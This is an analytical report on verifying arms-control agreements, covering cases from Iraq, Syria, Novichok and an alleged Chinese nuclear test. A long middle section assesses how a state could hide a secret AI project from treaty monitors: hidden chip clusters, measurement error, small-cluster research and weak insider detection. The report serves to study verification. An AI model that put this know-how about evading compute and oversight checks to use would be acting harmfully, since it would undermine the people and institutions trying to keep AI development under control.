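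The inspectors told the Security Council in April 1995 that they did not believe this. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them in weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Afraid of what he would reveal, Iraq led inspectors to boxes of documents at Kamel's chicken farm and claimed he had hidden them there without the government's knowledge. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

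The purchase records and the defection exposed different parts of the secret. Iraq had bought the growth medium from foreign companies, so inspectors could check its account against records it did not control. They could show that the account was false and estimate how much Iraq might have made. But they could not tell from the purchase records whether Iraq had used, spoiled or buried the missing growth medium. This became the main problem after 1995 because Iraq's records of what it had destroyed were incomplete.

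### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, less than a month after a nerve-agent attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has since confirmed that all the declared chemicals and facilities were destroyed. This removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war.

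Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW doubted the declaration almost at once. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have failed to declare or that inspectors could not verify. In 2017 sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had. Syria took none of the steps the Council requested.

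Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. They had information suggesting that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 declared ones, may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. That month, they found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets designed for chemical weapons at several undeclared sites. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Syria*.

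Later in the year, Syria declared another production facility and two storage sites, and inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs (Reuters, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*). In November, OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior said a team had identified what was probably more weapons equipment, and a Syrian minister said more than 100,000 pages of documents had been handed over (both reported by Asharq Al-Awsat).

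The 42 bombs were empty. The finds made public so far suggest that the old government had kept the means to resume chemical warfare, but not that it had another arsenal as large as the one it gave up in 2014. Further finds could change that assessment, because many sites remain unvisited, some of them in mined or otherwise dangerous areas. In addition, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one location near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the OPCW.

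Inspectors can prove a declaration false much more easily than they can prove it complete. Suppose five of 100 suspected sites hold weapons and inspectors visit 20 at random. They have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, which is enough to show that the state lied, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding all five. They would have to visit 88 sites to have a better than even chance of finding them all. Inspectors in Syria should do much better than chance now that they have witnesses and documents to guide them, which they lacked under the old government.

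Russia has dismissed the findings, and its delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". Syria's new rulers have an interest in blaming their predecessors, but the inspectors found the bombs themselves, and the OPCW had been publishing its doubts about the declaration for a decade before those rulers took power.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichok late in the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, publicly disclosed them in 1992. Russia prosecuted him for revealing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994. When Russia joined the chemical convention in 1997, it declared about 40,000 tonnes of weapons, the world's largest stockpile, but no Novichok. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

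Less than six months later, someone put a Novichok agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal, a former Russian spy, survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who was responsible. British police used travel records, camera footage and residue of the agent in a hotel room to trace the attack to Russian military intelligence officers. In 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

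In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories, and then the OPCW, found a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Britain now also says that Russia "highly likely" killed him in prison in 2024 with a different toxin. In November 2026 it repeated all these charges in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

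Russia denies the poisonings and says it never had a programme called Novichok. Its officials have correctly pointed out that other countries know how to make such agents. A few have made small samples for defensive research, so the chemical alone does not identify the culprit. The case against Russia rests on both the chemical and the movements of the suspects, two of whom told Russian television that they had gone to Salisbury to see the cathedral. Russia's prosecution of Mirzayanov for revealing the programme's secrets is also hard to reconcile with its claim that the programme never existed.

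There is strong evidence, then, that Russia kept or remade at least a small amount of an undeclared nerve agent. The poisonings do not show whether it has enough for military use. The convention bans any quantity for use as a weapon, but by Nitze's standard a supply large enough only for assassinations would not be militarily significant. Such a supply would also be nearly impossible to find by searching. In 2022 the State Department found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the convention (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

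### Why nobody has called a challenge inspection

Unlike the biological convention, the chemical one has inspectors, but they did not stop Syria or Russia. They routinely watch states destroy declared weapons and check that declared chemical plants are not being misused. Russia could pass every such inspection while keeping an undeclared laboratory elsewhere, and the OPCW's staff cannot decide on their own to look there. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, reminded governments in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", even where allegations of chemical weapons use are credible.

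To deal with undeclared sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Negotiators considered challenge inspections the convention's strongest safeguard, but no state has requested one in almost 30 years.

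A state accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention has about five days to hide evidence before inspectors enter the suspected site. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them in. A government could not dismantle a large plant in that time without leaving traces, but it could easily drive away a small stock of nerve agent. It can also insist on managed access, which limits what the inspectors see. The great powers would not accept an inspection system without that right.

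The accuser also has to name a place to inspect. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival has a hidden stock, but thinks there is only a 25% chance that any such stock is at the suspected site and will stay there until inspectors enter. The inspectors then have only a 20% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, the government should still be 75% sure that the rival is cheating, but the rival will announce that international inspectors have cleared it. The government may therefore do better to keep its suspicions and sources secret.

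A government may also fear that requesting a challenge inspection will provoke one in return. Many governments have defence laboratories or chemical firms that they would rather not let a hostile state select for inspection. Because no government has ever used the procedure, the first request would look like a grave act, and this makes every government less willing to make it. Regular use from the start might have made such inspections routine.

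After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples from British territory instead of seeking an inspection in Russia. This was sensible, because Britain had the samples but did not know where in Russia the agent came from. Member states have also created special teams for Syria, one of which can name those responsible for attacks. Britain wants the OPCW to do the same in Ukraine, where it accuses Russian forces of using riot-control agents, which the convention forbids in war. All these arrangements respond to attacks that have already happened.

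The OPCW is also short of money. Members had not paid about €20 million of their 2026 contributions, a quarter of the budget, and Dallafior asked all her divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### Insiders and satellites

Satellite images helped to start several of these investigations but were not enough to complete any of them. Much of the missing information came from Pasechnik, Alibekov, Kamel, Mirzayanov and the Syrian experts whom inspectors have interviewed since 2025. Insiders mattered in the nuclear cases too, but inspectors could often confirm their accounts by swabbing surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Investigators of biological programmes depend more on insiders to explain the work's purpose.

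Governments can't count on a senior scientist defecting in time. Pasechnik left 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. If the programme averaged 30,000 staff over that period, it had one such defection in about 510,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a programme with 500 staff would have about a 1% chance of one in ten years. The Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave, and a freer country would presumably find it harder to keep its secrets. But a small programme in a closed state might never have a defector.

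Insiders can also lie or be mistaken. Curveball, for example, invented Iraq's mobile laboratories. The accounts that proved reliable matched evidence that their sources could not have arranged. Alibekov corroborated Pasechnik from a more senior post, tissue samples and wind data supported the reports from Sverdlovsk, and Iraq's suppliers had records of what they had sold.

A good source is of limited use to governments that believe only part of what he tells them. Kamel's defection became the standard proof that inspectors could miss a large programme in Iraq, and American officials cited it in the months before the 2003 invasion. But in his interviews with UN inspectors in August 1995, Kamel had also said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of either.

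## Could a secret AI project evade a limit?

No treaty limiting AI exists, so there are no past violations to study. The evidence on whether a government could cheat on one consists of proposals and estimates, some by people who want a treaty. Nobody has tried the proposed checks on a state determined to hide something.

### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.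 The channel could help after an accident, but it would not expose a secret project, because the government running the project would decide what to report.

US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned no way for either government to check this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state-media report, says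 Xi spoke more generally of the need to keep AI under human control. It also reports that Washington had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that Beijing objected.

Six AI companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It might produce auditors with experience of AI companies, which a treaty would need, but it has no bearing on a project that a foreign government is hiding.

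### What a hidden project would leave behind

A secret project to build an advanced AI system would need chips, electricity, buildings, specialists and algorithms (the methods for training and running a model), and each of these leaves some evidence.

| Need | Evidence it leaves | Why monitors might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Manufacturing and sales records | Records contain errors, and chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones |
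| Electricity | Grid connections, generators and waste heat | Many lawful data centres and factories use as much |
| Buildings | Construction and cooling equipment in satellite images | An AI data centre can resemble an ordinary one |
| Specialists | Hiring, payments, and staff who talk | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Algorithms | Papers, code, or unexplained improvement in a released model | A good idea can fit in one person's memory |

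The first three are the most promising for monitors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes data centres and chips as the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and helped draft an agreement that would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Scher lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung and SMIC, and suggests that monitors could work with them to track new production.

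That narrow supply chain is less reassuring because it includes SMIC, a Chinese company. If Washington suspected Beijing of cheating, it would have to rely partly on production records from a company that Beijing could instruct. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind", which would limit what SMIC could secretly supply today, but a treaty would have to keep working after that gap closed.

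Whether a project could hide depends most on its scale, which is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the figures in the table include an assumed equal amount for the servers and cooling around it.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Share of a world total of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts | 0.000004% |
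| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 0.005% |
| 500,000 | 700 megawatts | 0.25% |

Eight chips use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Ten thousand use as much as a large factory, and 500,000 need the output of a medium-sized nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more with each watt, so the last figure will fall. If the chips of 2029 were three times as efficient as the H100, the largest project in the table would draw about 230 megawatts and would still be hard to overlook.

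Monitors can locate a building without knowing what happens inside it. Suppose they screen 2,000 large users of electricity, two of which are secret AI sites, with a test that flags 90% of AI sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others. They will flag about 42 sites, of which perhaps two are violations, so each flagged site has only about a 4% chance of being one. A treaty would therefore need a routine way to request inspections of dozens of buildings.

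### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for verifying limits on large AI projects, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Monitors would have to establish that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

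Three of the six layers monitor the chips. One relies on security features built into the chip, which would keep a trace of its activity for monitors to analyse confidentially. This offers the most detail, but monitors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and states might have to replace insecure chips. Another layer uses devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator declared.

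The remaining chip-based layer uses sensors such as power meters. The operator declares what its chips computed, and a separate secure computer repeats parts of that work to check the declaration. The meters provide an estimate of how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that total, undeclared work used the rest. Errors in the estimate can hide undeclared work. With an error of 2%, a data centre containing 100,000 chips could use 2,000 of them for undeclared work without anyone noticing.

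The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. States could start on these almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified with the chip-based layers, but they expect that a cheat could get round these layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

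They argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, so six together would provide a great deal of redundancy. This is believable for declared data centres. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, all six would miss it only 5% of the time. Detection is less likely for a hidden data centre because, as Scher emphasises, checks on how chips are used can cover only the chips that monitors know about. If only the three personnel-based layers applied, with the same 40% chance each, they would miss a violation 22% of the time. Those three layers might not be independent either. If staff are too frightened to report a project, interviews will probably fail to reveal it too, and intelligence agencies often depend on the same people.

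The plan from Baker and colleagues is also limited to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which spares universities and small companies from surveillance. A secret project could do a good deal below that level.

### How much computing power could a state hide?

A MIRI researcher has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under an agreement. In its Plan A, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumes that a hidden project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029. Both figures are conjecture, and the researcher's 50-fold range mostly reflects how little is known.

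Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3, one of the strongest models of 2024. A project with 10,000, the low guess, could repeat that training in about 1.6 times as long. The high guess of 500,000 would be enough to do it about 30 times faster than Meta did, or to train a much better model.

Monitors would have to account for more than 99.75% of the world's AI computing power to rule out a secret project as large as Plan A's by counting alone. If they traced 99%, the missing 1% would be 2 million H100-equivalents, four times what the project needs. Most of the missing chips would probably be broken, scrapped or badly recorded, but monitors could not confirm this from records alone, just as inspectors could not tell from records what had happened to Iraq's missing growth medium.

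How much a secret project could gain from 0.25% of the world's computing power depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. If lawful developers continue at a slower pace, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents might face rivals with 5 or 10 million and would struggle to keep up. Under a complete halt, it would have no competition, so any progress would put it ahead.

The best reason for confidence is that other states could respond quickly. Suppose the rival state has a fifth of the world's chips, or 40 million H100-equivalents, in monitored data centres. That is 80 times the hidden project's supply, so a training run that took the cheat a year would take the rival less than five days if it knew the same methods. States that have scrapped their missiles cannot rebuild them this fast. But a fast response would not be possible if the rival cannot work out the cheat's methods,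 and it would come too late if the first state to finish can use its AI to do lasting damage at once.

### Research on small clusters

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, and inventing them takes much less computing power than training a large model. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Even 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the low guess, could run 1,250 experiments of that size at once.

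The finding overstates what a small team could achieve. Barnett's study covers ideas that succeeded, but finding them also took experiments that failed. Researchers in the industry report that many ideas work in small trials and then disappoint in large ones, so they need bigger experiments to find out which are worth using. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A team confined to eight chips might produce plenty of promising ideas but have no way to tell which were good.

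How much this matters can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose an agreement stops all advanced training just after a developer has used 10 million H100-equivalents for three months on its largest model. A hidden project with 500,000 has a twentieth as many, so it would need 60 months to repeat the run by the same methods. But if its research halves the computing power needed every *h* months, it can wait *t* months for better methods and then train. It finishes after

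*t* + 60 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) months.

A project can waste its chips on poor methods by starting too early, or lose time by starting too late. The table gives the shortest possible time to finish. For a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the figure of 60 becomes 3,000.

| Research halves the computing needed | Years to match the last lawful model with 500,000 | Years with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 250 |
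| Every 24 months | 4.5 | 16 |
| Every 8 months | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Every 4 months | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Without better methods, the smaller project is hopeless. When research is fast, a project with one-fiftieth of the chips takes only a little over twice as long, so a treaty that only counted chips would be much weaker in the bottom row than in the top one. The table overstates the cheat's chances because it ignores the chips used for experiments and assumes that every new method works at full scale.

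Foreign governments usually took between four and seven years to find evidence of hidden nuclear work. If they were as slow with AI, the larger project in the last two rows would finish before they found evidence of it. But they suspected Fordow after only about a year, and like Fordow, a data centre drawing hundreds of megawatts is a big construction project. The smaller project would be easier to hide but would need to stay hidden for longer.

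Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce limits on AI research. Eight, including search warrants, sting operations and rewards for informers, are meant to find covert projects. Twelve, such as resident auditors and automatic code review, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Scher acknowledges that five of the 28, including appeals by national leaders to obey the rules, are not really verification. Many of the others need years of development.

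Inspectors could look for signs of a small secret project by reviewing the code of each big training run for methods that nobody had previously disclosed. A team that discovered something useful on a small secret cluster would want to apply it on a large one, and the large ones would probably be under supervision. This check would be most useful against teams with a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which satellites and power records would miss. A project with 500,000 chips of its own would not need the supervised clusters, so the check could miss it.

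Making the research illegal would also slow it down. Scher informally estimates that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, eight months in the table would become at least 80, and the larger project would again need five years. Such a slowdown may be realistic for companies and academics, but a government running its own secret project would be unlikely to prosecute the people working on it.

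### When AI does the research

Detecting a secret project becomes harder if AI systems can do the research themselves. At present, such a project needs both experts and chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to advanced AI development, few enough for intelligence agencies to monitor many of them. He argues that once AI can do most of the work, a project will need only the chips, and the software that replaces the experts is easy to copy and hard to find.

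Insiders would then be a much weaker safeguard. At the Soviet biological programme's rate of senior defections, a project with 500 staff would have about a 0.25% chance of such a defection over two and a half years. Scher suggests offering insiders asylum for their families and large payments, like those the US financial regulator makes to informers. If such incentives made defection 100 times as likely, the chance would rise to about 22%. If AI then allowed the same project to manage with 50 people, the chance would fall to 2%.

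Monitors could also use AI to search trade records and satellite images. They could inspect every instruction given to an AI system doing research on a declared chip, though it would be wrong to watch a human researcher that closely. An agreement might also ban models that are good at AI research. But Scher warns that nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability, and some useful models are small enough to run on a home computer. An agreement signed before AI can do the research would be much easier to verify than one signed afterwards.

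A covert project can start with everything that other developers have published or failed to protect, which saves it years. But its own discoveries may also leak, and its rivals would then learn that it exists and how to catch up.

Limits on large training runs therefore resemble limits on nuclear plants, which states have hidden for years but struggled to finish unnoticed. Limits on research are more like the Biological Weapons Convention, under which permitted and forbidden work can take place on the same laboratory bench. Scher, who favors such restrictions, is uncertain how easy they would be to verify.

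### Monitoring that doubles as spying

Better tools for monitoring AI may make states less willing to accept monitoring because, as Daley argues, the same tools can extract secrets from old data. The scanner that checked Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty could measure only what it was built to measure, but records of a data centre's activity can reveal more as tools improve, even long after an inspection.

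Suppose a state gives monitors detailed readings of its data centres' power use. When the state signs the agreement, analysts can use the readings to tell only whether the chips were training a model or running one. A few years later, better software might use the same readings to estimate how large the model was, or which experiments the developers had abandoned. The state can't take the readings back, and it has to decide whether to share them without knowing what they will eventually reveal.

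In Coe and Vaynman's model, an improvement of this kind makes cheating easier to catch but also raises what the other side could gain from a conflict. If better software raised the value of an attack from 56 to 60 in the earlier numerical example, an agreement that was safe when signed would become unsafe, even though neither party had changed its behaviour.

A partial solution is to analyse the data where it is and release only the answer. Scher describes automated code review that would report whether a program broke the rules without showing the program to an inspector. If such a system answered 20 yes-or-no questions a day, its answers over a year would total 7,300 bits, which is less than a kilobyte and far too little to reconstruct a large model.

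The inspected state would have to be sure that nothing else was leaving the building, and the monitors would have to be sure that the reviewer had seen the right code and nobody had tricked it. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides could guard together, but these do not yet exist in the form a treaty would need.

Deleting the raw data afterwards would address Daley's concern more directly, but investigators often need old records to catch a liar. They could discredit Syria's account of its barite purchases because the shipping documents still existed. Monitors who had agreed to keep only the answers could not return to the data with a better question.

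### Software inside weapons

The talks closest to producing an AI treaty are about autonomous weapons, and a limit on these would be harder to verify than any cap on AI training. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and attack targets based on sensor data instead of human input. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, agreed in Geneva to spend two more years working on an international instrument.

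They did not agree that it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may recommend a binding protocol, and that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the outcome.

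A large training run occupies thousands of chips in one place for months, which gives monitors a chance to detect it. Software that lets a drone choose its own targets is harder to detect because it can run on a chip inside the drone. A state could use the same aircraft with or without human approval, and switching between the two might require only a change of settings. An inspector could therefore see how a drone was set during the inspection but not how it would be set later.

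Sampling would not solve this. If inspectors checked 100 drones at random from a fleet of 10,000 and all of them required human approval, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the fleet broke the rule. But a software update could make that result out of date the same day, whereas a similar result for missiles stays useful for some time because adding warheads takes work that satellites or later inspections may detect.

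To learn more, inspectors would have to read the code, which would show them how the weapon recognises a target and therefore how to fool it. Few armed forces would accept this. Military drones also fit Vaynman and Volpe's description of the worst case for arms control, because the forbidden use looks like the permitted one, and armies and businesses both use the technology widely.

The rule may also be vague. If an officer approves 200 targets in an hour, spending an average of 18 seconds on each, one government could say that a human was involved in every decision and another that the machine made them all. The understanding that Bessent described would not settle which was right.

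A drone's design may provide some evidence of a violation. A drone that cannot receive signals after launch cannot wait for a person's approval, although a radio link does not prove that anyone uses it. Soldiers also recover crashed drones, and engineers can examine their software. As with the chemical weapons used in Syria and Salisbury, this sort of evidence usually becomes available only after an attack.

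### A test that would settle most of the dispute

Optimists and pessimists about limits on AI disagree mainly about how long monitors would take to find a hidden cluster of a given size, and how fast a team with a small cluster could improve its algorithms. Governments could measure both before signing an agreement.

Several allied governments could measure how often hidden clusters would be found by having one team conceal clusters of different sizes among ordinary data centres while another searched for them, using only the records, sensors and intelligence that a treaty would provide. They would have to count false alarms as well as discoveries. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat proposed safeguards, and this exercise would combine the two. It would need a fair number of clusters, because even if the searchers found ten out of ten, they could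 be 95% confident only that their true success rate was above about 74%.

To estimate the second quantity, a research team could work for a year under close supervision, with 1,000 H100-equivalents and the best AI assistants available, and then test its new methods on a much larger cluster. If the methods halved the required computing power only once in that year, the slower rows of the table would be about right, and monitors would have years to find even a large hidden project. If they halved it three times, the bottom row would apply, and counting chips would give little protection unless monitors could also find clusters of a few thousand chips.

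Finding the hidden clusters would prove less than missing them, because the people hiding them would be citizens of open countries with nothing to fear from being caught.

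## Has suspected cheating made states abandon limits?

When a government suspects a rival of cheating and then abandons a limit, the suspicion may be the reason, or it may be an excuse for something the government already wanted to do. The government will give much the same public explanation in either case. Better evidence comes from what it wanted before the suspicion arose and how it treated other agreements it thought the same rival was breaking.

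### The alleged Chinese test

The American charge that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 depends on decoupling, which means muffling a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy never reaches the rock, so distant sensors record what looks like a much smaller explosion. On the day DiNanno made the charge, the CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban monitoring network, said that more detailed analyses had not changed its finding that no recorded event matched the charge. The network's detection limit of 500 tonnes of TNT is roughly 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

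Washington released some evidence eleven days later. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for it to assess the cause with confidence. It placed them about 60 km apart, though positions calculated from such faint signals are rough.

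Independent experts were cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) gives his estimate of the size as perhaps tens of tons of TNT if the explosion was unmuffled, and hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne if it was muffled.

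A faint tremor on that date is unremarkable in itself. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, covering a region about 750 km across. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one, which was too strong to be the alleged test. The timing of the 30 events suggested to him that mines and other industry had caused most of them. Yeaw's event is suspicious because of its location.

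Satellite pictures do not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of one group of tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, and an underground test might leave nothing to see. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident. In a 1957 American test meant to show that a weapon would not go off by mistake, the weapon exploded with an unexpected force of 500 tons of TNT.

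China called the charge "outright lies" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to restart its own tests, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests*. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, notes that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation when Yeaw released his data.

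Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, finds the charge highly credible. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026), he argues that DiNanno and Yeaw must be drawing on secret intelligence, because they also described Chinese preparations for larger tests, and no seismometer could have recorded those preparations. That is a fair inference, but outsiders cannot judge from it how good the intelligence is, and Ford is hardly neutral, since both men used to work for him. The charge is still unproven, though it is somewhat stronger than when DiNanno made it, because there is now a signal from roughly the right place.

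### Did suspicion drive American policy on testing?

American suspicion of Chinese nuclear testing predates the order to resume American tests. In August 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had committed a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In May 2020 American officials discussed conducting a quick nuclear test, partly to pressure Moscow and Beijing in negotiations. A State Department report in June, drafted before the alleged test, listed more concerns about Lop Nur.

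President Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" in October 2025, citing other countries' programmes. Within days he told a television interviewer that Russia and China were testing underground and that "we're gonna test also", according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Yeaw made the same connection in February, when he said that a country that keeps to zero yield while its rivals test lives at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2026).

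Given this sequence, suspicion could have caused the order. DiNanno's speech came more than three months later, so it can only have justified the order afterward, but the intelligence behind the speech may have reached the president before he gave the order.

Some of the pressure for testing had other sources. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, publicly urged full-scale tests in July 2024, mainly on the grounds that computer models could not guarantee the reliability of American weapons. Trump also worries about the size of China's arsenal, which is growing whether or not China tests. The day after he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said of the Chinese, "They'll catch us within 10 years" (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*).

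Ford better illustrates the effect of suspicion. He has recommended small American tests since about 2019, arguing that rivals are learning from theirs while the United States learns nothing. He says he would prefer that nobody tested. If he means it, he resembles the reluctant government in the stag hunt, which arms only because it distrusts its rival.

It is unclear what Trump ordered. He addressed the Department of War, which does not test nuclear warheads, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that some people took him to mean missiles. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. In the same season, the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the test ban, according to *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026).

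Washington's actions since then have been milder than its statements. In May 2026 it joined Britain and France in proposing talks among the five nuclear powers on detecting tests of any size. In September American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been quietly discussing the alleged test with China. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise a muffled nuclear blast (Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026)). By late November it had announced no nuclear explosion of its own.

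The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) adds that CNN reported talk of reciprocal visits to test sites and a Chinese offer of visits to weapons laboratories, and that Chinese officials denied making the offer. Yeaw told diplomats in New York on 8 October that the treaty's monitoring was not fit to verify zero yield, and the US mission, announcing his talk, called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". That description suggests the US government wanted more than to catch cheats.

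The lack of an American explosion is weak evidence of restraint, because tests take time to prepare. The Energy Department has estimated six to ten months for a simple test and two to three years for one with full instruments. A stronger reason to doubt that Washington simply wants to test is that China would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would. The United States has already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, compared with China's 45. On technical grounds alone, the ban benefits Washington even if China cheats a little. Suspicion probably did contribute to the October 2025 order, but nothing published so far shows that Trump would have kept to the moratorium without it.

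### What Moscow believed about American germ weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Many Soviet officials apparently thought the renunciation was a trick. Alibekov, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the American sites.

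The Soviet belief that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme was wrong, but not absurd. In 1975, Congress discovered that the CIA had kept a few grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. That was not a weapons programme, but a suspicious analyst in Moscow could easily have taken it for part of one.

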